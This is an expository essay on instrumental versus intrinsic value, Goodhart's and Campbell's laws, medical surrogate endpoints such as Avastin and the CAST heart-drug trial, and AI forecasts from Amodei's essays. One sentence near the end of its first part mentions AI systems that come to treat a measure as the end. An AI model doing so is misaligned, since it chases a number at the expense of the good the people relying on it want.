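# Instrumental and intrinsic value in judging technological progress, and how measures replace the goods they stand for

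## What instrumental value, intrinsic value and proxies are

Instrumental value is the value a thing has because it leads to something else that is good. Intrinsic value is what a thing has in itself. People value most technology instrumentally: they want a vaccine for the illness it prevents and a washing machine for the hours it frees. Goods such as a longer life take years to show, so people who plan or judge a technology usually watch a measure, a quantity they can observe and record. A measure that stands in for a good that is harder to observe is called a proxy. A proxy can improve while the good does not, as happened with a cancer drug in the United States.

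### A drug that shrank tumours

In February 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Avastin (bevacizumab), taken with an older drug, paclitaxel, for women with a type of breast cancer that had spread. The approval rested mainly on one trial. Tumours responded in 48.9% of patients on both drugs and 22.2% of those on paclitaxel alone, according to *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010), a memo by the FDA's director of cancer drugs. Median progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse, was 5.5 months longer with Avastin. Overall survival did not differ significantly between the groups.

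The FDA's approval required Genentech, the maker, to confirm the benefit in two more trials, where the gain in median progression-free survival was between 0.9 and 2.9 months. By 2010 four trials in breast cancer had looked for longer survival, and none had found a statistically significant gain. Genentech also had no evidence that the drug eased symptoms, and roughly 1% of the patients who took it died as a result. On 18 November 2011 the FDA announced the end of the breast cancer approval (Karst, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*, 2011). *Efficacy and Safety of Bevacizumab Combined with Chemotherapy* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2015) pooled the randomised trials and found that adding the drug cut the rate of progression by about a quarter but did not significantly improve overall survival.

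Avastin might still extend life slightly. In the first trial, the estimated death rate was 13% lower with the drug, with a margin of error from 28% lower to 5% higher. But the FDA lacked good evidence of longer survival to weigh against the drug's clear side effects.

The good here was a longer or more comfortable life, and Avastin was a means to it. The measure was progression-free survival, which doctors judged mostly from scans. The FDA treated it as a proxy, which medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint. The dispute was partly about statistics and partly about what the good was. Some of the FDA's outside advisers thought that holding the cancer back for 5.5 months was itself a clinical benefit, whether or not the patient lived longer, but their committee voted five to four against approval.

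### Where the chain of reasons ends

One way to find out what is ultimately good is to keep asking why something is good. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) gives the example of helping people in need. Helping them is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. If someone then asks why their pleasure is good, a natural reply is that it just is. Another person might stop a step earlier or a step later. But if each thing owes its goodness to the next, the chain has to end with something that has intrinsic value, meaning that it does not owe its goodness to anything else and that it explains the goodness of all the rest.

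Philosophers call any value that a thing has for the sake of something else "extrinsic value." The most common kind is instrumental value, which a thing has because it leads to something else that is good.

The same thing can have both instrumental and intrinsic value. Health lets people work and travel, and many people would say it is also good in itself. Planners can usefully ask how much of a thing's value would remain if it led to nothing else. Health would probably keep a good deal of its value, but tumour shrinkage would keep almost none. A patient whose tumour shrinks but who lives no longer and feels no better has gained little and still has the side effects of treatment.

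Philosophers disagree about which things have intrinsic value. Hedonists admit only pleasure and the absence of pain, most others want a longer list, and John Dewey doubted that anyone can judge ends apart from means. The American philosopher William Frankena drew up one of the fullest lists, which includes life, health, knowledge, friendship and freedom. It does not include relief from drudgery, at least under that name, which suggests that people want such relief largely for what it makes possible.

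### Two meanings of technological progress

"Technological progress" can mean that people are able to do more than before, or that the world is in a better state than before. New capability has instrumental value when it leads to a better state, but it may not. For example, Avastin made doctors somewhat better able to hold back breast tumours, but there was no evidence from four trials that it helped patients live longer.

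A capability can also fail to benefit people for more ordinary reasons. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both work, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that regulation and misplaced fears have greatly reduced what people get from them. He also grants that a vaccine against every infection would not by itself rid the world of infectious disease, which also depends on poverty and inequality. People can also use a new power to do harm. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects AI to bring "almost unimaginable power" and finds it "deeply unclear" whether human institutions are mature enough to wield it.

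Capability is much easier to measure than how well people live. A laboratory can report a faster chip or a higher test score within days, while a change in people's quality of life may take decades to establish. That makes capability a tempting proxy for progress as a whole.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Proxies often work well enough until people start using them as targets. The best-known statement of this problem comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who recounts its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation used the quantity of money as an intermediate target because they thought they could manage it. There were several ways to define that quantity, and each country tended to pick the one that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships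 had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

He offered this as a half-joking aside, with no theory behind it. He has since described two ways it happens. The people being controlled have a new reason to change their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities have their own reason to report success, so they may adjust what they do or ignore manipulation they notice.

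The shorter, popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary for researchers, credits it to a remark by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about examination performance. Her article, *'Improving ratings'* (1997), dealt with the growing audit of British universities.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes, probably before Goodhart, since versions of it go back to 1969. In a paper of the mid-1970s he stated it as two "pessimistic laws": the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it tends "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart said that the number stops being informative, while Campbell also said that the work it measures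 gets worse.

One of his examples was a schools project in Texarkana, in the southern United States, that paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. In another example, from Soviet industry, a nail factory made its largest nails when planners judged it by the weight of its output and its smallest when they counted nails. Nobody had falsified the output, but the country still went short of the nails it needed.

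The popular wording of Goodhart's law, that making a measure a target always ruins it, is too strong. Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal, and he pointed out that some indicators, such as the American census and cost-of-living index, seemed fairly resistant to distortion. He wanted researchers to find out why. The law is better understood as a tendency, and the amount of damage depends on the measure and on the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly people or machines select or alter options to raise the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the failure as using a metric that can improve a system to the point where further optimisation is useless or harmful, so the measure may have done real good before then.

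### Two ways a measure replaces a good

When a measure takes the place of a good, one of two quite different things may have happened.

A measure can stop tracking a good even though the people who chose it still want that good. Central bankers in 1975 wanted low inflation as much as ever, but the quantity of money was no longer a guide to it. Selection alone can weaken the link, even when nobody cheats. A regulator that approves drugs because they show large early effects will approve some whose results were due to luck. The first Avastin trial stopped early, with 65% of the planned events recorded, and Pazdur acknowledged that its 5.5-month result might have been a "random high". The FDA still cared about survival, though, and reversed its decision when the later trials came in.

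Sometimes people come to care about the measure itself. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, on a long European holiday. They turned down the opera because it offered too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they were short of the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than their friends' company. He calls this value capture. In an interview in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says that it happens when a simplified and usually numerical version of a person's values "takes over".

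The difference matters because the remedies differ. If a measure no longer tracks the good it stands for, a better measure can fix the problem, and people who still want the good will welcome it. Someone who has come to want the number itself has no particular reason to welcome a better measure, and may not notice that anything is wrong.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether people believe in a measure or pursue it only because it is rewarded. During the Vietnam War, the US military began counting enemy dead because its earlier casualty estimates were not believable. Commanders then judged units by the count, and Campbell thought that having bodies to count became a military goal alongside, or instead of, holding territory. Some officers may have come to believe in the number while others only did what their superiors rewarded, but their reports would have looked the same. A fair test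 is whether people stop pursuing the measure, as those who still want the good will, once they learn that it no longer tracks the good and nobody will reward or punish them for pursuing either.

### What AI developers promise

Longer life, cured disease and an end to drudgery are among the goods people most often hope AI will bring. Amodei's 2024 essay is one of the fullest accounts of these hopes by the head of an AI company, and it is specific enough to use as a forecast from that year.

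Amodei's essay starts from what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. His forecast covers the five to ten years after it arrives.

Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. The gene-editing technique CRISPR is an example. He says the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and often could have made them years earlier. He infers that talent is in short supply and that AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts that a century's worth could fit into a single year,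 because cells take time to grow and experiments have to follow one another.

| Good | Amodei's forecast | A measure available early |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | Lifespan doubles, to about 150 years | Biological markers of ageing |
| Cured disease | Medicine can prevent or treat nearly all natural infections; cancer cases and deaths fall by 95% or more; most mental illness becomes curable | Tumour shrinkage |
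| End of drudgery | None; the future of work is an open question | Hours saved |

Amodei says the list has no rigorous method behind it and will almost certainly prove wrong in its details. His lifespan figure relies on the twentieth-century trend, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 years. Another doubling would bring it to 150. But much of the earlier rise came from preventing the deaths of children, and he acknowledges that slowing aging is a different task.

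Amodei adds in a footnote to his lifespan forecast that even if researchers had doubled the human lifespan within ten years, they might not know it yet, because a ten-year study is too short to show that people will live to 150. Ageing research at that speed has to rely on proxies, and Amodei guesses that it most needs "reliable, non-Goodhart-able biomarkers", meaning biological measurements that keep tracking ageing even after researchers start using them to select treatments.

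Proxies may be less of a problem for disease. Amodei observes that the average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, and that trials are slow largely because such small benefits are hard to measure. If a drug worked extremely well, a trial would quickly show that patients lived longer. Regulators will therefore need surrogate endpoints less if AI produces drugs like that, but will rely on them more if it produces many more drugs like Avastin.

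He promises least about drudgery. He expects people to find meaning mainly in relationships and in difficult projects that they choose for their own sake, even if a machine could do them better. He thinks the harder question is how people would earn a living once AI can do nearly everything more cheaply, and he has no settled answer. The hope that AI will end drudgery is therefore partly an inference from what the machines could do.

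Anyone planning or judging a programme of this kind should first settle what people want for its own sake. They should then choose a measure, test whether raising it brings about that good, and decide how hard to push on it. They should also watch for AI systems or people that begin to treat the measure as the end. Longer life, drudgery and progress as a whole are each test cases for this procedure. A written plan should help people keep the ends in mind as the work goes on.

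## Deciding what is wanted for its own sake

Philosophers have several tests for final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. None works in every case, but they fail in different ones, so a planner can use one test to check another.

### Asking what each thing is for

An old test is to ask what a thing is wanted for, and to keep asking until there is no further purpose to name. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle notes that bridle-making serves riding, riding serves strategy, and strategy aims at victory. He argues that unless people want some end for its own sake, their desire would be "empty and vain". He rules out wealth as the highest good because it is "merely useful".

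A planner can do the same with any line of a plan. Suppose a laboratory wants a better model of how proteins fold so that it can find drugs sooner, and wants the drugs so that fewer people are ill. When asked why illness is bad, most people either stop giving reasons or give one they are less sure of than the claim that illness is bad. Either response is a sign that the chain of reasons has ended or nearly ended.

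Some plans never reach anything wanted for its own sake. Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* opens with a warning from the political theorist Hannah Arendt about societies that judge everything by its usefulness: "utility established as meaning generates meaninglessness." A programme has this problem if its aim is to get more computing power to train better models, and better models to raise money for more computing power.

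The test can fail because people may stop asking in the wrong place, as a miser does when he stops at money. Aristotle noticed that the same man may identify happiness with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor, so a planner's answers will depend on whom they ask and when. The chains also don't all have to end at the same point. A planner who follows ten of them may well finish with four or five ends, although Aristotle thought happiness was the only thing people never choose for the sake of anything else.

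### Imagining the thing alone

G. E. Moore proposed a different test in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). The test is to imagine that a thing existed "in absolute isolation", with nothing before or after it, and ask whether its existence would still be good. A data centre would fail this test, because it would be worth nothing in an otherwise empty universe.

Moore warned against thinking that something must be good in itself because nobody can do without it. He accused utopian writers of this mistake. They filled their ideal societies with things like freedom, which may be necessary for anything very good to exist but which he thought had no value on their own. The pleasure of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful things passed his test far ahead of everything else. He called these "the sole criterion of social progress".

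The test gives poor results when someone applies it to the parts of a thing. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, a principle he called organic unity. When a person listens to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, the emotion without awareness of the notes would be worth little, as would the awareness without the emotion, but the two together are very good. A planner who isolated each element of a friendship (the talk, the favours, the shared meals) might conclude that none mattered much and that a cheaper service could supply each one. It is safer to isolate the whole before looking at the parts.

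Moore's test also relies heavily on the judgement of the person using it. Moore was sure that freedom has no value in itself, but William Frankena included it in his list of intrinsic goods. Imagining freedom in isolation more carefully is unlikely to settle their disagreement.

### Getting the same result another way

Planners usually have a real alternative in mind, so they can ask the easier question of whether people would lose anything if they could have the further good without this thing.

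The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reasoning behind this substitution test. If A is good only because it leads to B, and B only because it leads to C, then all the value lies in C. Someone who finds a shorter route to C that skips B therefore loses nothing of value. For example, a patient loses nothing by replacing a weekly injection with a pill that has the same effect.

Other things are harder to substitute. In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives the example of people who want mink coats and will not exchange them for plastic parkas, even if the parkas are warmer. They must want the coats for more than warmth. Games are an even clearer case. Hurka and Tasioulas discuss the philosopher Bernard Suits's view that a game's rules exist to forbid the most efficient means to its goal. A helicopter to the summit is no use to someone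 who wants to climb the mountain.

Someone may refuse a substitute because the original had another use that nobody mentioned. The owner of a mink coat, for example, may refuse a warmer parka because the mink also shows that its owner is rich. The remedy is to add the missing benefit to the substitute and ask whether the owner would accept a parka that was warmer and impressed the neighbours just as much.

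A refusal also shows only that a person values the thing, not that the thing has value. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, separates the two. Penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anybody knew what it could do. A miser values money for its own sake, and Langton thinks he is foolish to do so. The substitution test is therefore good for finding out what people treat as an end, but a planner still has to judge whether they are right.

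### Whether satisfaction could be the end

Planners could avoid much of this work if they could aim at satisfaction and ask people how satisfied they are. The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known argument against doing so in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked. They would feel as though they were writing a great novel or making a friend, but they would actually be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, and they would not know they were there.

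Nozick thought that people have good reason to refuse. They want to do certain things, not only experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and somebody in a tank is hardly brave or kind. They also want contact with a world that people did not make up. If he was right, two lives can feel the same from the inside without being equally good.

The argument is less decisive than it looks, because some people may refuse out of distrust of the machine or reluctance to leave the life they know. One way to check is to reverse the case. Suppose a person learns that they have been in the machine all along and can now unplug and start a quite different life outside. Someone who would neither plug in nor unplug may just be attached to the life they have. A hedonist can also hold that people who refuse are making a mistake. But Moore thought it absurd to prefer a world containing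 only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure and also knowledge, love and beauty.

Even if the hedonists are right that pleasure is the end, reported satisfaction is only evidence of it. People may give a high score on a questionnaire because they have come to expect little, or because they want to please the person asking. Planners who reject Nozick's argument should therefore still treat the score as a measure rather than as the end. Those who accept it have a further reason for caution, because even a perfectly accurate score could leave out part of what people want.

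### Final value and intrinsic value

So far this report has used "for its own sake" and "in itself" to mean much the same thing. Korsgaard argued that philosophers had confused two distinctions by treating intrinsic value as the opposite of instrumental value.

Something has final value if it is good as an end, and instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value is about where the goodness comes from. In the strict sense, a thing's value is intrinsic only if it comes from the thing itself, and extrinsic if it depends on something outside it.

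A thing can therefore be an end even though its value depends on its circumstances. Tucker's *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* quotes Korsgaard's further remarks on the mink coat. A person might list it with travel and peace of mind among the things they have always wanted, which suggests that they want it for its own sake. Yet nobody would care about coats if people did not feel the cold, so Korsgaard thought it absurd to call the coat's value intrinsic. Langton explains that happiness had a similar place in Kant's ethics. People always want it for its own sake, but Kant held that it is good only when the happy person also has a good will.

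This confusion matters for technology because it makes too many things look replaceable. Suppose a conversation is worth having only if both people enjoy it. On Korsgaard's account, they may still want the conversation for its own sake, with enjoyment as a condition of its being good. Someone who confuses the two distinctions will conclude instead that the conversation is a means of producing enjoyment, and that a drug with the same effect would do as well.

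### Things valued for their history or setting

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, agreed with Korsgaard's conclusion but thought that part of her argument for it failed. She had pointed out that our desires may be what gives things their value. They replied that people might give a thing value purely because of its own features, and its value would then still be intrinsic. Similarly, people's conventions make a chess move legal, but whether a particular move is legal depends on the move and the position on the board.

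Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen looked for things that people value for their own sake because of their relations to other things. A wilderness may be valuable because humans have never touched it. A dress may be valuable because it belonged to Princess Diana, and an exact copy would not be. They thought Diana's admirers do not see the dress as only a means of feeling close to her, though a critic might. The wilderness is a clearer example, since it would keep its value even if nobody could ever visit it.

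Philosophers such as W. D. Ross, who held that only facts can be good in themselves, can describe these cases differently. On their view, the fact or state of affairs *that an untouched wilderness exists* is good. That fact includes the wilderness's relation to humans, so the fact's value is intrinsic. This view also makes values easier to compare and add up, because only one kind of thing can have them.

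Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that if it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is good, not the other way round. They also suspect that the opposing view appeals to people who think the only proper response to value is to bring about more of it. Some valuable things call for other responses, such as protecting or cherishing them.

Tucker disputes the examples. He argues that Diana's dress would lose its value if she had been a villain, so its value derives from the value of her life. He thinks a thing with final value cannot get that value from something else. He says the dress has sentimental value, which is neither final nor instrumental. But he concedes that it is unclear how his argument would apply to an untouched forest, which leaves the wilderness as the strongest of these cases and the dress as a weak one.

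A perfect replica would not be an adequate substitute on any of these accounts, so a planner does not need to settle what exactly has the value. A plan may therefore need to name particular things to protect, such as a forest or an archive, as well as quantities to increase.

### Parts of an end

A means can also serve an end by being part of it. Playing the slow movement is a constitutive means to playing a symphony, because an orchestra that skipped it would not have played the symphony. Hiring a hall is an ordinary, instrumental means, since the orchestra could borrow or own one instead. *Means and Ends*, an essay on Aristotle's ethics, explains that the phrase translators usually render as "means" is closer to "things toward the end", which covers both kinds.

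The substitution test does not separate constitutive means, which are part of the end they serve, from final ends, since people lose something if they give up either. Trying to describe the end fully without mentioning the means helps to tell them apart. A planner can fully describe a patient's recovery without mentioning the hospital's scheduling software, but a full description of a friendship has to include time that the friends spend together. An assistant that took over all their messages and visits would therefore remove part of the friendship rather than provide it more efficiently.

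Many goods, like health, are both ends and means. Aristotle said that people choose honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues partly for the sake of happiness, but would choose them even if nothing came of them. The same is true of knowledge. Knowing how a disease develops helps doctors treat it, and many people would be glad to know even if the disease had died out.

Some goods, such as knowledge, are valued both for their usefulness and for their own sake, and a plan should allow for cases where people get only one of these benefits. If an AI system reliably picks the right drug for each patient but no human can follow how, people get most of the use of medical knowledge without the understanding. That may be well worth having, but it would be wrong to report it as a full gain in knowledge.

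It also helps to write down who each end is good for. Korsgaard (2025), in *Natural History of the Good Selections*, argues that everything good must be good for someone. Others disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a villain whose health is good for him, though one might deny that it is a good thing that he has it. On either view, "knowledge" and "health" are incomplete as aims until planners say who will have them.

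Frankena's list is a useful check against leaving something out. Lightly grouped, it includes:

- life, consciousness and activity; health and strength
- pleasure, satisfaction and happiness
- truth, knowledge, understanding and wisdom
- beauty and aesthetic experience
- virtue; love, friendship and cooperation; a just distribution of goods and evils
- harmony in one's own life; power and achievement; self-expression; freedom
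- peace and security; adventure and novelty; a good reputation

For each item, planners can ask whether the programme would increase it, reduce it or leave it unchanged. The reductions are the most useful to find. A system that reads medical scans might improve patients' health but reduce radiologists' sense of achievement, and a plan that mentioned only health would omit that loss.

The list leaves out wild places and species, at least as separate items, though many people now think they have value in themselves. Moore would have removed freedom from the list. Planners should resist scoring each item and adding up the scores, because if Moore was right about organic unities, the total would not be the value of the whole. Some philosophers also think that certain goods cannot be compared on any common scale.

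### Dewey's objection to fixed ends

All of these tests depend on people being able to settle their ends before looking for means. The American philosopher John Dewey thought people could not do this. He argued that the world keeps changing, so the solution to one problem becomes the source of the next, and an end in one situation is a means in another. He therefore held that no list of things worth having for their own sake could be permanent.

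In his *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey used a comic story by Charles Lamb to show how ends depend on means. Some villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and from then on they build houses, shut pigs in them and set them on fire. This is obviously absurd, and Dewey argued that it would not be if ends had value apart from what it takes to reach them. Sensible villagers would ask whether roast pork was worth a house, and would probably decide that they wanted it only if they could get it without losing so much.

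Planners should accept that people often learn what they want by seeing what it takes to get it. A team that sets out to keep patients alive as long as possible may change its mind when it sees what the last few months of treatment are like.

But people need something to judge by when they revise their ends. The villagers can see that their method is absurd only because they also care about having somewhere to live, and the medical team changes its aim because it cares about suffering. Each group judges one end by others that it holds fixed for the moment. The aesthetician Monroe Beardsley went further than Dewey and argued that nothing has intrinsic value, since even if something did, nobody could know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if we can't know whether anything has intrinsic value, it doesn't follow that nothing does. Planners should act on Dewey's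 objection rather than Beardsley's. They need a list of ends, but should treat it as a draft and expect to change it when they learn what the means involve.

### When a means becomes an end

Ends also change because people grow attached to the means. John Stuart Mill gave the classic account of how this happens. He believed that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and he faced the obvious objection that people also want virtue, money and fame for their own sake.

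In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill argues that happiness is made up of parts, such as music and health, which people want for themselves rather than as means to happiness. He adds that something first wanted as a means to happiness can become part of it. Money is at first desirable only for what it will buy, but people associate it so strongly with those things that many come to want the money itself, and are happy to have it and unhappy without it. Mill thinks that virtue becomes part of happiness in the same way, and that life would be poor if people could not acquire new sources of pleasure like this.

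Mill's account is convincing as psychology but less so as an argument about value. He says that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. Critics have long replied that "visible" means able to be seen, while "desirable" means worth desiring, and people desire many things that are not worth desiring. His claim that people want only happiness also risks being empty, because it can hardly be false if anything a person wants for its own sake counts as part of their happiness.

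Mill did not approve of every means that becomes an end. He thought people should love virtue as strongly as possible, because it does so much good to others. The love of money, power or fame was acceptable only until it did more harm than good to the general happiness. He also warned that people can keep pursuing something out of habit after they have stopped wanting it, and that a habit is no evidence that its object is good.

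These remarks suggest a criterion that does not depend on Mill's view that only happiness matters. When people come to want a means for its own sake, the change is a gain if they can say what is good about it, apart from its original purpose and the fact that they now want it, and if pursuing it adds more to their lives and other people's than it takes away. If either condition fails, the change is a mistake.

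People who practise music usually come to want the practice for its own sake. A child practises scales in order to play pieces. Years later the same person may look forward to practising, and can explain that they hear more than they used to and enjoy the concentration and the slow improvement. If a pill gave them the same skill overnight, they would lose something they value, though they might not miss every hour of scales. But a violinist who plays through an injury, or who gives up performing and seeing friends to practise more, is giving up more than the practice is worth.

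Hoarding money usually fails the criterion. A miser who goes cold in winter with a fortune in the bank has given up much of what money is for. If he says he is saving in case of disaster, he still values the money as a means, and the only question is whether he needs so much. If he says he likes having it, he has found something good about it, but that pleasure is small compared with the discomfort of a cold house. A contented miser who lives comfortably, harms nobody and loves to watch his balance grow is a harder case. A hedonist should call this a small gain. Someone who thinks pleasure is worth more when people take it in something worthwhile may still call it a mistake. The criterion can't be used to settle which of them is right, because they disagree about what is good.

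Most cases are easier. The friends who cancelled dinners to reach their daily step count gave up one of the better things in life for a number that was supposed to help them live well.

### Sorting a statement of aims

Official aims tend to mix ends with means and measures. Suppose the leaders of a medical AI programme promise to help people live longer and healthier lives, to deepen human understanding of disease and to let patients make their own decisions about treatment. They also promise to build the world's largest medical model, discover fifty new drugs and raise patient satisfaction to 90%. These six aims are of different kinds, although they sound equally important.

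| Aim | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, healthier lives | Final end | People would want health even if it led to nothing else; longer life is listed provisionally, since people may want the years mainly for what they do with them |
| Understanding of disease | Final end and instrument | It helps doctors to find cures, and would keep some value if the cures came by luck |
| Patients deciding for themselves | Constitutive means | It is part of running one's own life, and is missing when someone else makes the same choice for the patient |
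| The largest medical model | Instrument | Nobody would lose anything if a smaller model worked as well |
| Fifty new drugs | Instrument and measure | The drugs can make people healthier; the number fifty only records how many there are |
| 90% satisfaction | Measure | It is evidence of how patients feel about their care |

Instruments and measures are easy to confuse, since neither is worth having for its own sake. An instrument brings about a good, while a measure indicates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a medical test that shows a patient to be healthy. The result is good news, but it doesn't make the patient healthy, and neither would changing the recorded result.

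"Fifty new drugs" needs the most care because it combines the two. The programme could reach the number with fifty drugs like Avastin, which shrank breast tumours but was never shown to help patients live longer. The leaders would do better to promise treatments that make people healthier and report the number of drugs separately. The model could move from the statement of aims to the budget.

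## Choosing a measure and testing it on the cure of disease

Once planners have decided what they want, they need something to measure while the work is under way. Medicine is a good place to learn how to choose it. Medical researchers have relied on surrogate endpoints for decades, and have often checked later whether patients lived longer or felt better. They have made some serious mistakes and developed formal tests to avoid repeating them.

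### Why planners use proxies

The usual reason is speed. A trial cannot show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer until enough of them have died, and the number is large when the benefit is small. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula is:

deaths needed ≈ 31.4 ÷ (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the death rate on the new treatment divided by the death rate on the old one. The figure 31.4 is based on an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. For a drug that cuts the death rate by a quarter, the hazard ratio is 0.75 and researchers need about 380 deaths, which can take many years in a slow-growing cancer. Tumours usually start growing again, or progress, well before patients die, so researchers can count the same number of progressions much sooner.

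If a drug halved the death rate, about 65 deaths would be enough, which supports Amodei's point that proxies are less necessary for very effective drugs.

Proxies also save money. Zettler (2025) explains in *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review* that a trial with a surrogate endpoint needs fewer patients as well as less time. And some goods cannot be observed directly. No doctor can see that the last cancer cell has gone, so in practice "cured" means that the cancer has not returned for some years.

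A planner usually has several possible measures to choose from. For a cancer drug they include:

| Measure | What researchers record | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour response | Share of patients whose tumours shrink by 30% or more | How long the shrinkage lasts, and harm from the drug |
| Progression-free survival | Time until the cancer grows or the patient dies | How patients feel, and what happens to them after the cancer grows |
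| Overall survival | Time until death from any cause | How patients feel |
| Quality of life | Patients' answers to questionnaires | Length of life, and patients too ill to answer |

The first three measures are listed in the order their results arrive, and each is closer to what patients want than the one before. A sensible default is to use the closest measure whose results will arrive before somebody has to decide. Quality of life is outside this order because researchers can ask about it from the first week.

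It also matters who measures the result. The doctors who run a trial often know which drug a patient is on, and may see more tumor shrinkage than there is. Zettler gives the example of a melanoma treatment that needed a response rate of at least 17% to count as useful. The trial's own doctors put the rate at 18.8%, while independent reviewers reading the same patients' scans put it at 10.2%. But Zettler found no overall difference between the two kinds of reading across 20 cancer drug approvals between 2020 and mid-2024, although those were all drugs that had succeeded. Naming an independent reader before the work starts takes little effort, at least for a sample of the results.

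### Heart drugs that raised the death rate

The best-known failure of a medical proxy involved heart rhythm. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produced many extra beats. Several drugs suppressed these beats very well. Doctors prescribed them to survivors, hoping to prevent deaths, though no large trial had shown that the drugs did.

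The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and whose hearts produced at least six extra beats an hour. In the first stage, researchers tried up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on each patient until one suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats. Only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed went on to the second stage, in which researchers randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo.

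In April 1989 the institute stopped the use of encainide and flecainide in the trial because too many patients were dying. Echt and colleagues gave the final figures in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythm, which doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent.

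Researchers continued with moricizine, which they still hoped might help, but stopped that part too in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it.

Extra heartbeats did predict death in patients who took no drugs, but it was a mistake to infer that removing the beats would remove the danger. Doctors treating one patient at a time could hardly have discovered that the drugs were killing people, because they saw heart tracings improve, and when a patient died, the damaged heart was an obvious explanation. It took a comparison group to show the harm.

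### Drawing the causal paths

Planners can look for this kind of mistake by drawing a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For the heart drugs, the hopeful diagram was a single chain:

drug → fewer extra beats → fewer deaths

The true diagram was probably closer to this:

- damaged heart muscle → extra beats
- damaged heart muscle → death
- drug → fewer extra beats
- drug → new and dangerous rhythms → death

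Extra heartbeats and deaths went together mainly because damaged heart muscle caused both. Suppressing the extra beats, which served as the proxy, did little to the damage, and the drugs could also cause death in a way that did not involve those beats.

A treatment can therefore improve a proxy without helping patients as much as expected. The proxy may be a by-product of the disease, as fever is of infection. It may lie on only one of several paths by which the disease does harm. Or the treatment may have side effects that the proxy does not reflect. An unmeasured effect can also be beneficial, in which case the proxy understates the treatment's value.

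Cancer drugs can fail in the same way as the heart drugs. In December 2014 the FDA approved olaparib for some women with advanced ovarian cancer, based on tumour response in 137 patients, with no comparison group. Zettler reports that olaparib reduced survival in a later trial, in which 266 patients received either olaparib or chemotherapy. The company withdrew the drug for that use. Zettler points out that a toxic drug may shrink tumours and still kill patients, or make them too ill to continue treatment.

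The most useful arrows in such a diagram run from the treatment to the good without passing through the proxy. Each needs its own measure. In a drug trial, this usually means recording side effects and deaths from every cause, even if the trial is too small to show whether patients live longer.

### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice gave the idea a mathematical form in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). He wanted a surrogate good enough that researchers who tested whether a treatment affected it would also be testing whether the treatment affected the true outcome. Call the treatment Z, the surrogate S and the true outcome T. His definition leads to four criteria that researchers can check:

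1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are related.
4. Once researchers know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells them nothing more about the true outcome. In symbols, P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

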